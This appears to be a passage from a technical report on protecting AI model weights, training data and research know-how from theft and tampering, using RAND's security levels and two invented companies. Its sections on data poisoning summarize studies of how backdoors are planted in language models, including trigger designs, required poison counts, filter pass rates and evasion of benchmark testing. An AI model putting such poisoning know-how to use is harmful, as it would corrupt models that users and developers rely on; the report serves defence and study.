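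RAND then scored the feasibility of each vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Experts gave estimates and commented on the provisional scores, partly in workshops where they could argue with each other. The final scores only approximate the middle of the experts' opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND set aside claims that documented attacks contradicted.

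A score describes the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Success means a real step towards the weights, which may be only one part of a longer attack. The chance rises with the number of attempts. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

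A prominent company that many groups attack therefore faces more danger than a single score suggests.

RAND used the scores to help decide which protective measures belong at which level. A measure against a vector is usually introduced at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and its own staff can ignore those vectors.

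The levels are cumulative. SL1 relies mostly on commercial security products, and SL2 applies good practice across the whole organisation. From SL3 on, RAND wants fewer people and programs to have access to the weights. The benchmarks require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, the most important protections must be in hardware. At SL5, all weights except those in production use must also be kept on a network with no outside connection.

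### How far to trust the levels

RAND's levels are based on informed opinion. RAND did not build a system to meet any of the benchmarks and then attack it, so its claim that SL3 will probably stop a criminal syndicate is not based on a measured failure rate. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, who know the systems well but whose employers would have to pay for the measures.

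The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also agreed more about digital break-ins than about spies, physical intrusion and supply chains. RAND expects its scores to understate the danger from states, partly because most state attacks never become public.

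The benchmarks are more useful for finding gaps than for predicting whether an attack will fail. Gaps matter because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Guarding a data centre does little to protect the weights if an engineer keeps a second copy on a poorly protected server.

RAND covered only the theft of weights and left out data poisoning because thieves seldom need it. Its five classes of attacker can still be applied to tampering, since a group's staff and budget don't depend on its aim, but its lists of attacks and measures need additions. An attacker would have to move two terabytes to steal the language model but might be able to spoil the weld model by changing forty labels. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes filling this gap with voluntary NIST standards that give integrity the same importance as confidentiality. The highest integrity level in the proposal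 would defend against the same attackers as SL5.

### Protecting know-how

In July 2026, RAND researchers extended the scale to know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines *algorithmic insights* as the new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers ways to train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more efficiently, but not weights, raw data or anything already public.

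Such knowledge can be worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed standard fell by half about every eight months, which means that a year's progress cut it by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A thief who obtained a year's worth of the best methods could, very roughly, train an equally good model with a third of the computing. Stolen weights can be used at once but provide only one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model the thief builds. However, the method is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

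Insights are also harder to guard. An engineer can describe some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation, and a visitor could read them off a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. The six new ones include departing employees, questions that draw a researcher into saying too much, and reading over somebody's shoulder. They describe the other 38 as inherited from the 2024 list, but these match it only loosely. For example, they include seduction, which was not on the 2024 list, and omit training an imitation on a model's outputs, which was.

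The 20 experts who took part worried most about people. They also judged that even amateurs could feasibly use several attack vectors, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. The researchers set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal and adds monitoring of staff, and ISL4 separates compartments by encryption. At ISL5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may not work on protected insights from home. The measures also include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

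A company can choose different levels of protection for its model weights and its know-how. But weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so strong protection for the know-how is partly wasted if the weights are easy to steal.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND outlined SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn it into a standard on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. It covers 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's families, including 11 on systems and communications and 9 on the supply chain.

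An *overlay* leaves the original controls in place, fills in their blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on personnel screening requires an organisation to rescreen staff but does not specify how often. The overlay sets the interval at 18 months for staff with the least sensitive access and 13 months for those with the most. An organisation that already follows the NIST catalogue can see what it would have to add.

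The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with whatever takes longest:

- **Facilities.** The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks. A company cannot easily add this to a finished data centre.
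- **Hardware.** Chip makers have to design security features into an accelerator before they fix the layout for manufacture, so a customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation.
- **Workforce.** The draft has five levels of sensitivity for jobs, each with its own checks and monitoring. A company needs time to build a vetting programme and to deal with employment law in each place where it operates.

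Because of this focus, a company that met all 43 controls would still not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and they plan to map those in later versions.

They wrote the draft mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that point, more of a model's value comes from its use inside the company than from customers, which makes a network with no outside connection more practical. The draft also covers tampering and loss of access, so it is broader than RAND's original scheme. How much of the building standard a company needs depends partly on whether it fears sabotage as well as theft, which is one reason to finish the ratings before hiring an architect.

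### Where developers stand

Public estimates put the leading developers two or three levels below SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible.

These are outsiders' judgements, and the companies disclose too little for anyone to check them. An incident in April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the higher estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected users. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders and suppliers, and this group came in through a supplier. But using a model is different from copying its weights, and a single breach does not disprove a claim about what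 a system will probably stop.

### Cost and lost research speed

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he expects the government to own them. Cheaper measures can also cause harm if a regulator imposes them on everyone. In a separate study drawing on seven US compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and weaken American competitiveness.

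Strong security would also hamper researchers' daily work. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. By 2026 the argument over protecting know-how had narrowed. Both sides mostly accepted that stopping strong attackers would require strong, expensive security, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth the expense.

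One reply is that only part of a company needs the strictest rules. Under the draft standard, approved and signed code runs next to the weights, while researchers can test less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the protected network. Nevo adds that the country can develop the tools for SL5 without using all of them immediately, and that having the option does not slow research. Nevo's argument is persuasive for research on secure chips, but less so for buildings, because somebody has to pay for them even if the company never adopts SL5.

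Nevo also explains why companies left to themselves will probably spend too little. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo, the strongest advocate of SL5, helped to define it as an author of both RAND reports. That does not weaken his argument about incentives, but his view of what SL5 requires needs confirmation from people with less of a stake in the scheme.

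### Whether SL5 is achievable

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving Security Level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless the present course changes.

The obstacles to preventing theft are large, but they seem to be matters of engineering, money and law. Current accelerators do not meet the draft's hardware requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory separate, and Nvidia does not claim protection against physical attacks. RAND kept measures that need new research out of its SL5 benchmark. The limits of private vetting may be harder to overcome, because a company cannot investigate an employee's past the way a government can. Thiergart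 and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough.

SL5 protection against tampering depends on a research problem that may have no solution. The draft standard requires companies to isolate all outside data and screen it for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that the breakthroughs needed may never come. A company could therefore reach SL5 for theft and still be unable to promise the same protection against tampering. Most discussion of whether SL5 is feasible treats the two as one question, which makes protection against tampering look more achievable than it is.

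### Secrecy and concentrated access

Giving fewer people access to a model also leaves fewer who might notice that somebody has altered it. *AI Integrity* is partly about "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves a particular person or group. An executive who wanted to plant such a loyalty would need fewer accomplices if only a few trusted employees could access the weights.

Two-party authorization helps, but less if both people belong to the same small group. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The ISL2 benchmark also includes protection for whistleblowers. Separating permission to read the weights from permission to read the records of who changed them lets a larger group, or an outside inspector, check the changes without being able to steal the model.

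Compartments can also keep useful knowledge from the rest of the world. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society gains more from spreading general improvements in AI or from restricting them, and they take no side. A company can use their levels to work out how to keep a method secret, but it still has to decide whether to do so.

### When the weights are public

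Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value, and the theft rating for that model drops to nothing. RAND advises considering the risks before publishing.

The ratings for tampering stay as high as before. The weld contractor started from a public model, and an attacker could have uploaded an altered copy under the same name. A publisher therefore needs to protect its training pipeline and signing keys as strongly as if the model were secret, and users need to check the signature on what they download. The signature does not help if someone tampered with the model before the publisher signed it.

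### Levels for the two cases

The weld contractor should aim for SL3 against tampering, because tampering with the labels and settings would most likely happen through its own employees. SL2 is probably enough against theft. SL3 would not stop a hostile state, which might want to sabotage a nuclear plant, but a small contractor could hardly afford SL4. The plant's owner can instead reduce the harm by having inspectors examine more of the images that the model did not mark.

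The language-model company should aim for SL4 against both theft and tampering, and for ISL3 for its know-how. If it resembles the real developers, it is at SL3 or below, so even SL4 will take years to reach. RAND advises organisations to make one level work well before investing in the next, except for items with long lead times, which a company in a hurry should start in parallel. The company could therefore start planning secure buildings and talking to chip makers now, in case a later model needs SL5. It would probably have to keep that model for its own research, because the SL5 network in the draft standard has no outside connections, so customers could not reach the model over the internet as they do the present one.

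## Protecting training data, tools and run settings from tampering

For both invented companies, the easiest way to tamper with a model is usually to change what goes into its training. An attacker who alters the finished file leaves a mismatched fingerprint behind, whereas training on altered data produces a genuine file with a valid fingerprint. The controls therefore have to start well before the weights exist. In pipeline order, a developer should:

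1. check new data, fingerprint them and record where they came from;
2. fix the exact version of every software package and verify it;
3. train in an environment that only approved inputs can enter;
4. let one person propose a training run and require another to approve it;
5. log every input, so that each set of weights has a *provenance record*, a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced it.

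### Admitting and fingerprinting data

A digital fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing one pixel of an X-ray image produces a completely different code. The weld contractor can hash each image together with its label, list the codes, and then hash the list to get one code for the whole data set. If that code changes, comparing the old list with the new one shows which image or label changed.

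*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes a procedure that uses such codes. An organisation signs data when it admits them, and anyone who later revises them signs the revision. The records go into an append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones, so a cropped image becomes a new entry beside the original. A computer checks the database's certificate whenever a training run uses the database. If the check fails, the organisation aborts the run and audits the whole database.

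This procedure shows that nobody has changed the data since the organisation admitted them, but the data may have been bad already. If somebody labelled forty cracked welds as sound before the contractor hashed the set, the false labels have perfectly valid fingerprints. A second inspector should therefore re-read a sample without seeing the first inspector's labels. Suppose the set has 4,000 images and 40 false labels. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of them is about

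1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

A single disagreement would not prove sabotage, because honest inspectors also disagree, but it would be a good reason to re-read the rest.

Data from the web are harder to check. Some public data sets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the old address. The NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a data set to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. The publisher can guard against this at little cost by adding a hash for each item to the list, so that developers can discard any download that does not match.

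Wikipedia publishes copies of its content twice a month at known times, so an attacker could also insert false text just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to remove it. According to an analysis cited by the NSA, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Wikipedia could prevent this by copying pages in random order, or by holding back new edits until somebody has reviewed them.

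Pages that a developer collects directly from the open web have no publisher's hash. The agencies suggest trusting such material only if it appears on many separate sites, and advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data not to use them for now. The language-model company would probably reject that advice, because it needs more text than trusted publishers can supply. Booth and colleagues recommend a more practical approach of recording the origin of data where it is known and marking the rest. The company could then give the marked data less weight or keep them out of the last stages of training.

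### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data. If an attacker must corrupt a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, a larger model is harder to poison because it trains on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on large language models (LLMs) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, normally about 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random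 tokens. The team intended these documents to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The team measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

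420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The share was 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-weight model, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, any defence that relies on poison being a noticeable part of the data is weaker. If the largest model's data consisted of 260 million documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents would also let 250 through if the attacker planted 25,000.

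Adding clean data does not help much either. Five months before these results, the NSA and its partners had suggested adding enough clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided these were few. But even in fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues found little benefit. They planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-weight model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked. This should worry the language-model company because it regularly adjusts its model using feedback from strangers.

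Clean data may help more when a model trains on it after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. When the team continued training another model on clean text only, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened. But the backdoor weakened at different rates in the few runs they tried, so a developer can't yet work out how much clean training would be enough.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

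Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included that later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then taught the models to do tasks by typing computer commands, using only clean data. The backdoor made a model issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

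One trigger was a particular company name in an ordinary file path, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. For 92.7 per cent of such requests, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Another trigger, a rare string of characters in material the model had to read, was less effective, with a rate of 10.5 per cent for the largest model. Counting any success in 32 attempts raises the rates, but an attacker may well get that many chances with a popular product.

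Ordinary testing would not have alerted a developer to the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. On a separate set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never issued the command.

Getting a model to take harmful actions seems to require many more poisoned documents than getting it to produce gibberish, so these results do not mean that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. The 0.1 per cent dose amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Even the low dose had some effect, though they did only one training run at each dose.

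An outsider also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages. They put test comments into saved copies of pages, so nothing reached a live site, and processed the copies with tools from a public data pipeline. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and the filters passed 5.5 per cent of what remained:

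0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to post about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The estimate is based on one set of public filters, and a company's private filters could be stricter or looser.

Graf and colleagues also found some evidence that later training helps remove bias. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models were clearly biased after this first training, but fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias, especially in larger models. At the highest dose of biased text, about 40 per cent of the bias remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest.

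Hu and colleagues, in contrast, found that larger models kept the backdoor better. The two findings may be compatible. Ordinary conversations are full of opinions and comparisons, so fine-tuning on them could correct a bias, but they would rarely include a backdoor's trigger. Neither team tested a model close to a trillion weights, so the language-model company should not assume that later training will remove a bias or backdoor introduced through the data it collected.

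Screening is still worth doing because it forces an attacker to plant more documents. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments before extracting text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot recent additions. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful about filters because their most effective poison was ordinary prose with no odd formatting to detect. They see more promise in checking a deployed model's actions before they take effect.

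None of the three teams studied image models, so these numbers do not apply directly to the weld model. The contractor's own data set is also small enough that people can inspect every image. The contractor is mainly exposed to this kind of attack through the public model it started from, because it never saw that model's training data.

### Software packages and model files

Training code relies on packages that other people wrote, and those rely on further packages. The weld contractor's script might name five packages and install fifty. If the script always installs the latest versions, anyone who gains control of one of the fifty can put new code into the next training run. *Pinning* a package means naming its exact version and hash, so that the installer rejects anything else. The contractor should pin all fifty and keep its own copies, so that the training computer never has to download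 from a public site.

Pinning does not help if the pinned version was already malicious, and it keeps out security fixes until somebody updates the package. The developer should review each update. Waiting a few days after a release gives other users time to notice if it is malicious, but an urgent security fix may be worth installing at once.

Booth and colleagues extend these checks to everything a developer acquires, including models, data sets, adapters and settings. They recommend checking where each item came from and whether anyone has altered it, then scanning and testing it before use.

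Model files need particular care because some can run code when a program opens them. The best-known example is *pickle*, a format built into the programming language Python that PyTorch users have long relied on to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can call functions. Normally the functions just create arrays of numbers, but an attacker can make a file that runs any command with all the permissions of the engineer who opens it. The command runs before anyone has tested the model, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

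Safer formats, such as *safetensors*, store the numbers in each array along with a short description of it. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The model's structure comes from separate code that can be reviewed. Converting a model to a safer format does not remove a backdoor in its weights, because conversion keeps the numbers that make up the backdoor. Some models also need extra code from their publisher, and running that code without reviewing it carries much the same risk as loading a pickle file.

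Booth and colleagues say only that developers should "consider" safer formats, and they give the task low priority. That priority seems too low for anyone who downloads public models, because the precaution takes little effort. The contractor could convert the public model once on a spare computer with no network connection, bring in only the converted file, and then wipe the computer.

### A closed environment for training

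The training machines should accept only approved data, packages and starting weights. A training job needs to read those inputs and write to one output folder, and it seldom needs the internet. Booth and colleagues recommend separating environments as far as feasible and giving each person and program only the access they need. They also recommend three separate stores, one for training data, one for weights and settings, and one for *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. One stolen account is then less likely to give an attacker access to everything.

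Software engineers already have a scale for environments like this. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for making software packages that users can trace to their source. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels, apart from a level zero with no requirements:

- **Level 1** requires a record of how the developer built the package. The record helps to catch mistakes, but anyone could forge it.
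- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform to write and sign the record, which protects the package against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3** requires the platform to stop builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing key away from the steps that engineers write. This protects against tampering during the build.

The scale suits training fairly well if the weights count as the package and the data as part of its source. At Level 3, an engineer's training script could not forge the record of its own run. The rule against builds influencing each other needs some adaptation, because a long training run resumes from checkpoints that earlier jobs saved. The developer can treat each checkpoint as an input. The platform records the checkpoint's hash when a job saves it, and the next job rejects any file that does not match, which also prevents anyone from swapping the checkpoint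 between jobs.

### Two people for every protected run

A closed environment does not stop an authorised engineer from choosing a bad setting. The definition of reward is especially sensitive. In later training, the language model writes answers, a program or reward model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Scoring agreeable answers slightly higher could teach the model to flatter users without causing any test of the code to fail.

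*Two-party authorization* means that a sensitive action needs the approval of a second person. Booth and colleagues list multi-party authorization among the measures that developers could use to protect weights and settings, in proportion to the risk, but they do not explain how to apply it to a training run. One workable design has four steps:

1. An engineer writes a run request that names an owner and a purpose. It lists the hashes of the data, code, packages, starting weights, run settings and reward definition.
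2. Software compares the request with the last approved run and displays the differences in plain words, such as "share of forum text: 4 per cent, previously 2 per cent".
3. A second person who understands those differences signs the request or sends it back.
4. A launch service, the only account that can start jobs on the protected machines, checks that two different people have signed. It recalculates the hashes and starts the run if they all match.

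The engineer can propose a run but cannot start one. If anyone changes a setting after approval, the hashes no longer match and the launch service rejects the request. An AI agent that proposes runs could use the same process, as long as it can never approve runs.

A reward definition is hard to review when the scorer is a trained model. The approver can instead ask for the scorer's provenance record, then compare how the current and previous versions score a fixed set of answers.

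A company that runs hundreds of experiments a week can limit the two-signature rule to some of them, because applying it to all would badly slow the work. The rule can cover only runs whose weights might reach customers or become the starting point of another protected run. Researchers could then experiment freely on separate machines, provided the resulting weights never enter the protected environment. If an experiment succeeds, they propose repeating it there as a new run.

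The original approval still holds when a run resumes with the same request after a chip failure. If an engineer wants to change a setting partway through, such as lowering the learning rate, the change needs a second signature, even outside working hours. The company therefore needs an approver on call, or an approved range within which the engineer on duty may adjust the setting.

At the weld contractor, only one employee may understand training well enough to judge a request. An engineer from the plant could act as the second person, which would also let the plant see directly how its model is made.

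In either company, approvers may start signing requests without reading them. A manager can check for this by occasionally submitting a request with an obvious fault. If someone approves it, the company knows that the second signature isn't working as a check.

### Recording what went into the weights

A provenance record describes who built something, by what process and from what inputs, according to SLSA's *Tracks*. The launch service already has most of that information, so the training platform can write the record automatically. For a training run, it should include:

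- the run request and both signatures;
- the data list and its hash, with a mark on any data of unknown origin;
- the order of the examples, or the random seed and code that reproduce it;
- the versions of the packages and system software, and the type of chip;
- the hash of each checkpoint, with the time of every interruption and restart;
- the hash of the final weights.

The record should include the order of the training data, because a bad order can bias a model even when the data are sound. Booth and colleagues also recommend tracking the versions of the tools that collect and prepare data. Developers can easily forget these tools because they may run weeks before training starts.

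The record takes up little space, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and the hashes of a million data files total 32 megabytes. The platform should write the record during the run. SLSA also accepts a record from a later build that reproduces the original, but only the weld contractor could afford to repeat its run.

A good record helps when somebody discovers a problem with an input. If a publisher announces that one of its text collections contained poisoned documents, the language-model company can look up which runs used the collection, then which later models and adapters started from the weights those runs produced. Without the record, it would have to suspect every model it has.

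### What the published guidance asks of a training run

Four sets of guidance cover parts of this work, and none covers all of it.

| Guidance | What it asks of a training run | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Separate environments, minimal access, monitoring, checks for poisoned data, records of origin | The methods, since it says what to do and seldom how |
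| NIST's control overlays for AI | Security controls from NIST's general catalogue, chosen for each type of AI use | Most of the detail, until NIST finishes the overlay for developers |
| SLSA build levels | A record of who ran what from which inputs, and isolated runs at Level 3 | Any check on whether the inputs are sound |
| Joint guidance from the NSA and partners | Signed data in an append-only store, and no run if the check fails | Approval of run settings and reward definitions |

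NIST finalized SP 800-218A in July 2024. SLSA is at version 1.2, which brings back a separate track for source code. The joint guidance came out on 22 May 2025. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages owners of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance. That group would include the nuclear plant in the weld case.

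NIST's overlays are much less advanced. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, published in August 2025, announced plans to cover generative and predictive AI, AI agents, and AI developers. In January 2026, NIST released an outline on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, the category that fits the weld model, and asked for initial comments by 13 February. That month's project page for AI developers still listed the mapping between the general catalogue and SP 800-218A as pending (NIST, 2025).

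The contractor could start with the joint guidance for its images and SLSA Level 2 for its training record. The language-model company should aim for Level 3 and work through all of SP 800-218A. Both would have to write their own rules on who approves a reward definition or a change in run settings, because the guidance leaves that to them.

### Signs that the controls are failing

Unexplained differences in the data are often the earliest sign of tampering. A computer can recalculate the hashes every night and compare them with the approved list. Most mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a script that converted the images to another format. But if nobody can find a matching change request, the developer should stop any run that uses the data until somebody explains the difference.

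The easiest way to find runs without an owner is to compare machine time with approved requests. A company with 10,000 accelerators has 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. If approved runs account for 225,000 and idle time and failed jobs for another 11,000, somebody used the remaining 4,000 for unapproved work, which is far more than it takes to fine-tune a small model. The weld contractor can't rely on this check, because an afternoon's training on one workstation is too small to notice in any total, so it has to control who can log in to the workstation.

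The third sign is a result that nobody can trace to its inputs. To test for this, the developer can choose a finished model at random and ask someone outside the team to list its data, settings and starting weights from the records alone. If that person can't complete the list, an input is missing from the log. An unusually good score that disappears when the contractor repeats the run from the logged inputs also suggests a missing input.

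The developer should not wait for the model's performance to change before looking for tampering. The NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in accuracy usually come from gradual changes in the input data, while sudden ones are more likely to indicate an attack. That is a reasonable guide to crude sabotage, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted left ordinary performance unchanged, so monitoring the model's accuracy would not have revealed them.

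## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A thief who copies a finished set of weights avoids the cost of producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs a description of the model's structure, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

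Weights are easier to guard than know-how because a two-terabyte file is too large to memorise. Most staff also need only the model's answers or test scores and never have to read the file itself. The controls below are therefore meant to let people use the weights without being able to copy them. The table lists the main measures that RAND adds at each level from SL2 to SL4.

| Point of control | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
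|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights only on servers; keys in a key-management system | One central, restricted store on dedicated devices | Isolated store with a hardware limit on its output rate |
| Transfer and use | Encrypted transfer | Software that gives access without allowing copying | Confidential computing, where available |
| Staff access | Hardware security keys; a log of every sensitive action | Approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Specialised hardware at every external interface |
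| Building | Guards and logged visitors | Searches for intruders and hidden devices | No other devices near the equipment |
| Monitoring | A watch on copies across the network | Automatic alerts and decoys | Logs that hardware protects from alteration |

### Storing and copying the weights

The company should start by counting its copies of the weights. The language model might exist as dozens of checkpoints, several backups, a converted version for serving, and a copy on every group of servers. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND treats keeping weights on a small number of controlled storage systems as a precondition for most other protections. A register listing an owner and a deletion date for each copy would help. Once a training run ends, the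 company could delete all but a few checkpoints and keep two backups in separate places.

Encryption makes a stolen weight file useless to anyone without the key, so the key needs to be stored separately. A key-management system run by different staff can release it to an approved server for a limited time. Neither the storage administrator nor the key administrator then has access to both the file and the key. Backups also need to be encrypted, with their keys managed in the same way.

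Encrypted storage stops protecting the weights when a server loads them, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. Every machine that serves customers therefore holds a readable copy in its memory.

The weld contractor can store its model on an encrypted disk and lock a spare key in a safe. But it ships the model inside the inspection software, so the plant's computer must be able to read the model too. After delivery, the contractor depends on the plant to control who can log in to that computer.

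### Controlling access by people and programs

At SL3, RAND wants authorised staff to reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For example, the language-model company could let its researchers only ask the model questions, run approved tests and start approved fine-tuning jobs. None of these operations would return the weights. Production servers shouldn't have debugging tools that print raw weights. The code behind the permitted operations should be short and use as little outside software as possible, because every extra feature gives attackers another place to find a flaw.

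Some engineers will still occasionally need direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handles this under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This applies two-party authorization to reading weights, so a thief who takes over one account is less likely to reach them.

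To protect the weights, Anthropic also blocks programs on company devices unless they are on an approved list, which stops simpler kinds of malicious software. Changes to especially sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviews, and a named team owns each critical part. Claude helps to review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files. RAND also recommends frequently comparing each server with a known good configuration, which would show whether somebody had installed something on it.

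None of this stops someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, and two terabytes fits on a drive smaller than a phone. RAND therefore recommends meticulous searches for unauthorised devices at SL3. The company also has to destroy old disks securely, since a discarded one may hold a readable checkpoint.

Insiders with legitimate access are the hardest to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers employees who have no access to the systems that process weights, but it excludes those who have access or can request it. It also excludes states that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders in general, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent despite the matching number. Two-party authorization constrains employees with access, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop them.

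These measures were among more than 100 new controls. Security staff made up 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that the standard anticipated. Partners that host the models must apply equivalent controls. This description comes from Anthropic, although outside auditors examined an early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic has since published a third version of the underlying policy, in which it concedes that it may be unable to meet the higher levels alone.

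### Limiting how fast data can leave

An *egress limit* caps the amount of data that may leave a protected network in a given time. It turns the size of the weights into a defence, because a slow theft gives the company longer to notice it. The arithmetic is simple:

size = number of weights × bytes per weight

time = size ÷ rate

A fast network connection carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, per second. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the language model's two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes, probably before anyone had responded to the first alert. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take about 23 days.

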